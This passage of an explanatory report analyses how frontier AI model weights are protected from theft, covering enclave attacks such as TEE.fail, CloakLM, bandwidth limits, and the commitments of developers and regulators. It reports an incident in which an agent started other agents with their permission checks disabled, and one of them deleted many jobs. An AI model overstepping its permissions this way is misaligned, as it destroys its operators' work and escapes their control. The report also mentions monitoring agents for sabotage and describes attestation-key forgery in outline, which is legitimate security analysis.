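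The favourable sources are less independent than they look. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, sells security services to AI developers, and its staff helped write the RAND study, the 2026 priorities and the paper with Anthropic. The agreement among RAND's many outside experts is better evidence.

Some products are already available. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the AI developer's service for running models in enclaves and checking them through Intel's attestation service, mainly to keep customers' data private. NVIDIA has published a design that lets a company run a closed model on its own premises while the developer keeps control of the weights. These examples show that the technology works outside a laboratory, but not that it protects the largest models at the scale of a popular chatbot.

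Confidential computing also adds roughly 10–20% to response times, according to measurements cited by Jain and colleagues, who say that most models run without it as a result. The protection has to cover every machine that handles the weights, because a thief can target any machine that lacks it. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends it across a full rack of chips, which should be enough for the 1 TB model. A model or service that spans several racks needs additional encryption for the traffic between them.

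### The TEE.fail attack

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on current Intel and AMD processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The device records only encrypted data, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor always encrypts the same value at the same memory address in the same way until the key changes. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats, and the researchers used such patterns to work out secret keys. A second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, exploits the same weakness.

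The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, which is the most serious result for model weights. With such a key, an attacker can forge a statement that approved software is running in a genuine enclave. The key management service would accept the forgery and release the data key. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers also used stolen attestation keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection and could run AI programs without an enclave.

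The attack is much less useful to someone who has only hijacked an account over the internet. It requires physical access and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the core of the server's operating system. A provider operator could plausibly have both, even though confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from provider operators. According to *TEE Anchor*, machines in well-guarded data centres are more resistant to the attack.

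That reassurance doesn't apply to models on customers' premises. In NVIDIA's design, the customer controls the building where the machine is kept, so a dishonest customer could spend as much time alone with it as they wanted.

If the key service accepts an attestation from any genuine chip, a thief who has hijacked the loader role might be able to use an attestation key taken from their own machine, without attacking one that belongs to the developer or its cloud provider. Developers can guard against this by releasing the decryption key only to machines they have registered that are running specific software.

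A full fix will probably have to wait for new processors. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media, and *TEE Anchor* says a fix would require changes to the encryption hardware. An older Intel technology for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption each time it wrote to memory, so a solution is known.

RAND requires enclaves at SL4 to withstand physical attacks, and noted in 2024 that those in AI chips didn't. After TEE.fail, the enclaves in the main processors don't seem to meet the requirement either. Enclaves can still give a developer a lot of protection against remote intruders, but the developer shouldn't count confidential computing alone as SL4 security.

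For SL5, RAND proposes putting the weights themselves, not just their keys, in a tamper-proof device similar to a hardware security module. The device could run and fine-tune the model but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no device like this in 2024, and the experts in the 2026 priorities study ranked developing such a device eighth in importance.

### CloakLM: scrambling the layout

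CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2026, needs no special hardware. It doesn't encrypt the weights in an AI chip's memory. Instead, it scatters them so that someone who copies the memory can't easily tell which piece belongs where. It does this in three ways:

- It loads the model's layers in a random order.
- It moves the pieces of each layer to scattered places in the chip's memory, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.
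- It fills the connection between the server and the chip with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

The program running the model keeps a map of where everything is, so its answers don't change.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 91% of the address ranges they checked occupied unbroken stretches of memory under the default layout, compared with 2% under CloakLM.

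To test whether CloakLM would stop a thief, researchers copied the chip's memory and tried to put the pieces back in order. They could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it.

The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At those rates, copying the 1 TB file would take nearly three hours instead of 16 minutes. But a model of that size is spread across many chips, and a thief who could copy from all of them at once would need much less time.

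CloakLM caused no measurable delay in the model's answers as long as it reshuffled the memory no more than about once every 1,000 steps. It mainly slowed start-up, adding 9 seconds for the smallest model and 36 for the largest. This delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a trillion-parameter model might take about 20 minutes longer to load, unless its chips can load in parallel.

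These results are promising but limited. The researchers didn't have the hardware to record traffic between the server and the chip, so they simulated that attack, and they tested CloakLM on a small image-type network rather than a language model. In this test, CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than random guessing on its yes-or-no task.

In the memory test, the attacker tried the pieces of the weights in different orders until one gave a known correct answer. A cleverer attacker might find patterns in the weights that show which pieces fit together. Jain and colleagues accept that attackers may adapt, and say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible.

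CloakLM assumes that nobody has compromised the server's operating system or hypervisor. An intruder who controls either can find the map and put the weights back in order. CloakLM therefore wouldn't stop someone who logs in to the model servers with a hijacked administrator account, or an operator at the cloud provider who controls the hypervisor. It is more useful against someone who can copy a chip's memory from outside, for example by attaching a device. A developer could combine it with confidential computing.

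### Limits on outgoing data

A thief with readable weights still has to move them somewhere else. A limit on outgoing data restricts how fast the thief can do this, whichever account they use and however they got the key. The limit applies to every byte that leaves, even if the thief compresses, encrypts or disguises the data.

One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server with two connections. Researchers can send in as much code and data as they like through one, but results come out through the other at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. For the 1 TB model file:

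- time to copy = 1,000,000,000 KB ÷ 400 KB per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years

(RAND also describes this limit as about 100 bits per second. It is actually closer to 900, so a developer should check which figure its engineers have used.)

RAND suggests combining its monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher with a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. A thief who controlled all 50 could take out 50 GB a month and would have the whole file in 20 months.

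A thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that a model can still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. In the running example, 4-bit weights would halve the file to 500 GB, and a quarter of that is 125 GB. This is close to the tenth of the full size, or 100 GB, that RAND tells developers to plan for. The 50 accounts would need only two months to steal 100 GB.

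Fifty full quotas come to 600 GB a year, or 60% of the file, far above RAND's target of less than 1%.

| Limit | Most that can leave in a year | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1% of the weights a year, for everyone combined | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

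To meet the 1% target, the developer would have to cut each of the 50 quotas to about 17 MB a month. It could run two servers at 400 KB an hour each, but not three.

At SL5, the highest level, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, the same total as the 50 quotas. Several people must review and approve each transfer, and the data must leave on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. The approvals protect the weights more than the monthly limit does, which looks generous for this level.

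A limit that holds for ten years is probably as good as one that holds for a century, because stolen weights lose much of their commercial value once better models are widely available. Two months is far too short. The danger from misuse may last longer if some of the model's capabilities remain harmful.

### Do output limits work without harming research?

RAND's experts were split on whether to limit how much data can leave the secure systems. The main argument for a limit is that a model is far larger than the results most people need from it. A quota of 17 megabytes a month is enough for millions of words of text, along with test scores and simple charts. Few researchers need to take out more than that, particularly if they can analyse larger results inside the secure systems.

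Researchers who study how a model works internally have a stronger objection. If each layer of a model produces 10,000 values per token and each value takes 2 bytes, one layer's output for one token is 20 kilobytes. A researcher exporting that layer's output would use up 17 megabytes after about 850 tokens, the length of a short article. Researchers could run the analysis inside the secure environment instead, but they couldn't easily share the raw data with outside colleagues.

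Doubts about whether the limit works are harder to answer. Developers sometimes have to copy the full weights, for example to a new data centre, so they need a fast route that bypasses the limit. A thief who got past the approvals for such a copy could move the whole file at once. An administrator might also be able to raise the limit if it is set only in software, rather than in hardware as at SL4.

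RAND also concedes that limits may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. At 400 KB an hour, a 10 GB model would take less than three years to copy, and a compressed version could take a few months.

The limits seem well worth having for large models and for work that produces mostly text. The case for them is weaker for small models, or where staff regularly move large amounts of data. A popular chatbot can't work within such limits, so RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. It also suggests that the security team check this interface for ways to extract the weights.

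Developers have published little about how they limit outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold their weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early controls of this kind, but it didn't give a rate. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a thief would need weeks or decades to copy a model.

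## What do developers' and governments' commitments cover?

Several leading developers have promised to protect their model weights, and California now requires large developers to publish how they do it. Most of these promises cover outside hackers. They offer much less protection against an employee who can already read the weights, and the public versions contain little about people who can change the permissions.

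We can compare the commitments by asking which thieves each one covers, whether those include insiders and administrators, whether it addresses control over keys and permissions or only encryption, and who checks compliance.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how developers will manage the risks of more capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 such policies and lists weight security among the parts they share.

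### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic recommended two-person approval well before it adopted a formal standard. Its *Frontier Model Security* described a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and staff have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying its "ASL-3" protections with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 protections are Anthropic's safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Those announced in 2025 included two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

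The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hacking programmes that don't specifically target Anthropic. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed its commitment on employees. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) preserves the reasoning in its changelog. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to come from a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) than from theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, but weaker if the thief posts them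 online, because one employee could then give everyone an unguarded model and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it might fix a jailbreak.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. It counted anyone who had standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or who could ask for temporary access. In the running example, that would include any researcher who can use the loader role, and probably the administrator too. The insiders left in scope are mostly those with no access to the weights, whom a strict key policy should stop anyway.

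Anthropic does still promise protection against a criminal who hijacks one of these employees' accounts. The same report lists ten controls, several of which would help against that thief:

- A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights.
- Network limits slow down large transfers out of sensitive systems.
- Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the secured area.
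- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

The storage restriction addresses copies made under weaker protection, which a key policy can't prevent. The hourly login depends on the limit on outgoing data, because at 10 gigabits per second a thief could copy the 1 TB model file more than four times in an hour.

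None of the ten descriptions mentions encryption keys or a requirement that a second person approve changes to permissions. Anthropic came closer in October 2024 with plans, which it called non-binding, to define all new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review changes. That review could catch an edit to a role or a key policy. Anthropic has redacted part of its description of two-person approval, so the rule may cover more than the public version shows.

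### What has changed since 2025

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly on weight security. For today's models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 and control what insiders can do with the models, "up to and including the company's CEO".

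Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has made a narrower promise to delay development when necessary to meet a higher standard, if either it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research or all its competitors can show strong safety measures.

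Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, still leaves sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope, according to a security blog's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of defending against them. It also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power at providers whose security varies and attackers have better models to help them. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic blocks other ways of getting unrestricted use of its models.

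The summary describes an incident that shows how much internal monitoring still needs to improve. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions, a visible sign that someone quietly copying a file would not have left.

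Anthropic has set dated goals for some of these weaknesses. It wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added security at data centres to that work, because it is building more of its own. These are public goals rather than commitments, and Anthropic can change them.

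Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists candidate research projects from February 2026, including three that bear directly on insiders: a study of using confidential computing throughout model development, a trial of continuous staff vetting, and a trial in which even researchers would never handle the raw weights. Anthropic chose two other projects as goals, although it may be pursuing some of these elsewhere.

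### Who checks Anthropic's work?

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a favourable result wouldn't show that the weights are safe.

Anthropic must get a fuller outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. The policy requires reviewers to be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from testing whether someone could take over a cloud account. But Anthropic can divide the work among specialists, so a security firm could review the protections against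 account takeover.

Anthropic has also voluntarily given outsiders access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine its developer's work. The review is useful scrutiny of Anthropic's reasoning, but it doesn't test whether a thief could get the weights.

Outsiders disagree about whether the standard covers cloud providers' staff. The online critique *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that all three run Claude on their clouds. A cloud employee with access to those machines might count as a sophisticated insider, a group the standard excludes, but most people would take "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. If the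 exclusion does extend to cloud companies' staff, the standard does not require protection against many people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has said less about which thieves it expects to stop. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High triggers security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a model that reaches Critical. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

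That gap became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI, already dealing with its models' break-in at Hugging Face, announced that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had changed several safety practices and was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said that it now monitored Astra for risky actions wherever the model works as an agent, including in training and testing, and that its monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. This monitoring is relevant to theft by the model itself but does not address an employee who copies the weights.

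OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, has sections on security and on input from outside experts. OpenAI describes it as focused on specific regulatory obligations, which suggests that new laws are getting developers to write more down.

Google DeepMind borrowed RAND's security levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommended roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help someone make weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Using an outside scale makes these recommendations easier to compare with other commitments, but it also limits them to the thieves RAND considered at each level. RAND left insiders out of SL2, so the recommendation for models that are dangerous only because they could help someone make weapons doesn't include protection against Google DeepMind's own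 staff. Google may well do more in practice, particularly after the Ding case.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, isn't among the 12 companies that METR compares and doesn't appear to have made a comparable public commitment on weight security. This matters less for its finished models, because anyone can download their weights. Its unreleased models still need protection, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether they get it.

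### What governments ask for

The EU and California have gone further than most governments, but neither sets a single standard that every developer has to meet.

| Measure | Date | Which thieves? | Keys and permissions | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025. The legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 | The developer decides, but has to include outside criminals and insiders | Strong encryption, secure key storage, and vetting of people who control access | The EU's AI Office |
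| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | "Internal or external parties" | Left to the developer | The state, which can seek penalties |
| Joint guidance from the US, the UK and allies | April 2024 | Attackers in general | Isolated storage and strict access controls | Nobody, because it is advice |

The *EU Code* is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for each developer to set a security goal that lists the attackers the developer intends to stop. For unreleased weights, the chapter calls for 256-bit encryption with the keys in a tamper-resistant chip, and for confidential computing where appropriate.

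The Code's rule on background checks is the part most relevant to an administrator who is dishonest or whose account is hijacked. It applies to people who could read or change unreleased weights, or who could get into the systems that manage access to them. In the running example, that would include the administrator as well as researchers who use the loader role. The rule at least treats control over access as being as sensitive as access itself, but vetting doesn't stop an outsider from using the administrator's account.

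Developers can depart from the listed measures if their alternatives achieve the same aims. This flexibility is sensible because a cloud customer's keys are usually in the provider's hardware modules, not in a chip on the customer's own machines, but it leaves a lot to the AI Office's judgement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what a company's framework might look like, using an imaginary developer.

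*SB 53* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording explicitly covers insiders. But the law sets no minimum standard for security practices, so a developer could comply with a fairly weak plan, as long as it published the plan honestly and kept to it.

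On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the plan covers how it protects model weights.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. However, the law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A government that stole a model and ran it quietly might cause no visible harm for years, and the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. The law protects whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that the published framework is false can report it. But legislators removed contractors from that protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1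 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The joint guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* came from the US National Security Agency and partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It advises organisations to isolate the storage of model weights aggressively, for example in a separate enclave or with a hardware security module. For a large model, the module would have to protect the keys rather than the weights, because ordinary modules can't hold a terabyte. The guidance is sound but gives little help on who should be able to edit the permissions. The UK government's own code of practice for AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is also voluntary.

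### How far along is SL5?

The SL5 Task Force, led by Lisa Thiergart, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a developer could build to. So far it has produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which has a target of 2028 or 2029. No developer has announced that it meets this level.

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence on how difficult extreme security would be. It set out to build a small version of its main systems on isolated networks, to see how much the isolation would slow its staff. In May 2026 it postponed the project's first phase by more than four months to work on more immediate improvements. Its early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It had done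 little on physical security, and it hasn't published how much the prototypes reduced productivity.

If current forecasts are right, the most valuable models will exist before the protections meant for them. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends that the industry have SL4 security at that point. Its own main round of security improvements isn't due until July 2027, and the SL5 draft is aimed at a year or more after that.

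The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted want governments to invest in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. They ranked such partnerships between governments and companies sixth in importance among the field's priorities, and better methods for auditing AI companies seventh.

### Should developers disclose more?

Critics think the published commitments are far behind the threat. AI Lab Watch, which published the critique of OpenAI's framework, wanted transparent outside audits, or at least the results of attempts to break in. It also wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expected to withstand, as Anthropic does, and to plan for SL5. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic's new security goals aren't commitments. A later post on the August Risk Report says weight security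 matters a lot and is "still stuck at ASL-3".

One of developers' two main replies is that attackers read these documents too. Anthropic redacts its security goals partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, and in its August report it withheld the caveats on six of the ten weight controls without identifying which six. It also withheld the weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. The other reply is that stricter rules take time away from research, including safety research, and that a developer that adopts them alone may fall behind less careful competitors.

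Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A thief who knew the exact limit on outgoing data, or which control had an exception, could plan around it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the basic facts that outsiders need. Anthropic publicly states which kinds of thieves its commitments don't cover, and this probably tells attackers little they couldn't have guessed. A developer could also disclose whether changing an encryption key's policy takes two people, without revealing who they are or how they approve it. An independent security firm could test the controls whose details are sensitive and publish only its conclusions.

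Secrecy also protects least against insiders, who may already know how the controls work. Anthropic shares its unredacted security goals with all full-time employees. But since July 2026, it has had to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.
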